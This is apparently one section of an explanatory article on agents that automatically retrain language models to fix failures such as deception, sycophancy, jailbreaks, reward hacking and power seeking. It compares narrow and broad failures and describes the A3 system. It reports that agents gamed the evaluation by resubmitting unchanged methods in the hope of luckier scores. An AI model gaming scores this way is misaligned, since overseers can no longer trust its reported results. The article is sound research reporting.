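For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the headroom on average over several runs, while the proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. This gap overstates how much better the agents' ideas were. The agents' figure averages the best method from each run, chosen from roughly 150 attempts, so lucky scores raise it as well as good methods. The human figure averages all the proposals, and the researchers never got to see how their ideas performed or revise them. Anthropic puts the agents' best deception method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal,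 so that proposal must have closed well over half of the headroom.

The best human and automated methods for deception also shared the same core idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The agents' main advantage was probably that they could test many versions of an idea, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a researcher. (A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of those attempts became a winning method.)

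### Did the narrow failures improve more?

Chen and colleagues did not sort the ten failures by type of cause. The labels below are judgements made for this comparison after the results were known.

Three of the failures are usually thought to have narrow causes. A jailbreak works when the model fails to refuse, and in several chat models a single direction in the model's activations largely controls refusal. In prompt injection, the model makes one mistake, which is to treat text as a command when it should only read it. Developers usually trace reward hacking to a particular badly designed reward.

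The other seven are better described as broad:

- Sycophancy and hallucination can each come from several training signals, as earlier sections described.
- Concealing uncertainty is close to hallucination and shares its incentive to guess.
- Social bias reflects associations that run through much of the pretraining text.
- Protecting privacy requires judging who should know what, which differs from one situation to the next.
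- Power seeking could come from any training task in which gaining resources or influence helps.
- Deception has several mechanisms. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate ones.

Retraining closed an average of 81% of the headroom for the narrow failures and 49% for the broad ones. Of the 120 ways to pick three failures from the ten, only three give an average as high as 81%. That would be fairly strong evidence if someone had assigned the narrow and broad labels before seeing the results. The failures also involved five models, but the pattern holds in the two that had both kinds. In Qwen3.5-2B, retraining closed 96% of the headroom for reward hacking and 79% for prompt injection, compared with 26% for sycophancy. In Phi-4-mini, it closed 67% for jailbreaks and 57% for privacy.

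The labels are easy to dispute, however. A model might learn to exploit rewards from many tasks, and reward hacking would then count as a broad failure. Reclassifying it changes the averages to 73% and 55% and leaves only two failures in the narrow group.

The tests also differed in breadth. All three deception tests came from one benchmark and covered only lying under pressure, which may be why deception came second despite being a broad failure. The sycophancy tests covered three quite different situations, and a poor result in any of them pulls down the geometric mean. On the feedback test alone, sycophancy improved by 67.7%, about as much as jailbreaks did overall.

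The order changed again when agents spent a week on the larger model GLM-4-32B, working on ten kinds of harm at once and scoring them with Petri. The best accepted method closed 42.5% of the headroom for concealing uncertainty, the second-highest figure, and 9.4% for helping with harmful requests, the lowest. Another method closed 43.2% for harmful requests, but the researchers rejected it because the model also refused too many harmless ones. The same trade-off limits steering along a refusal direction.

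On balance, the results lean towards the claim that narrow failures are easier to fix, but ten cases with disputable labels can't settle it. They give stronger evidence that a broad cause didn't prevent a useful repair. Even for sycophancy, which improved least, retraining achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement.

### An earlier system that starts from one example

The August experiment relied on existing tests for each failure. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described a system that needs only one example of the bad behaviour. One agent guesses what about the prompt caused the failure, then generates prompts with different wording or subjects to see which also fail. It also writes harmless counterparts so that the model doesn't learn to be defensive about everything. A second agent then fine-tunes the model with LoRA, adjusting the settings and the mix of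 harmful, harmless and general examples after each attempt.

These guesses are about which kinds of prompt trigger a failure, not where its cause lies in the network or the training data. The researchers tested the system on sycophancy, political bias and nested jailbreaks, which combine several simple tricks in one request. On an existing sycophancy benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct's failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. Its political neutrality score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. If perfect scores are 0% and 100%, the system closed about 38% of the gap for sycophancy and 45% for political bias. Scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed.

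Zhang and colleagues report that A3 did better on nested jailbreaks than a simpler method, which trained the model on corrected answers to the prompts that had produced its worst replies. The simpler method left failure rates of 19% on familiar kinds of prompt and 12.7% on new ones. The researchers didn't test the jailbreak repair on an outside benchmark, so their results can't show whether this narrower failure was easier to fix than the other two.

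The retrained model failed only 5.3% of the time on new kinds of sycophancy prompt that the system had generated itself, compared with 42.0% on the outside benchmark. How well the repair worked also depended on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the agent had to devote 85% of the training data to preserving general ability, and the sycophancy rate fell by only just over 2 percentage points.

### What nobody has tested yet

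Chen and colleagues tried their approach on a model close to commercial scale. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the best set of examples had closed 65% of the headroom in a Petri audit of ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on that particular audit, whereas Anthropic's full training has to cover many other behaviours, so the small gap doesn't mean the examples could replace that training.

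Anthropic acknowledges that the failures in the main experiment were narrower than those in commercial models, and that tests and audits only roughly approximate behaviour in real use. The approach also works only on failures that someone can already measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that in research without clear scores, agents' mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

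The researchers also did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some repairs for emergent misalignment failed when a prompt resembled the bad data, which is a reason for caution. A developer who applied one of these 30-minute fixes before the final stages of training would need to rerun all the safety tests afterwards.
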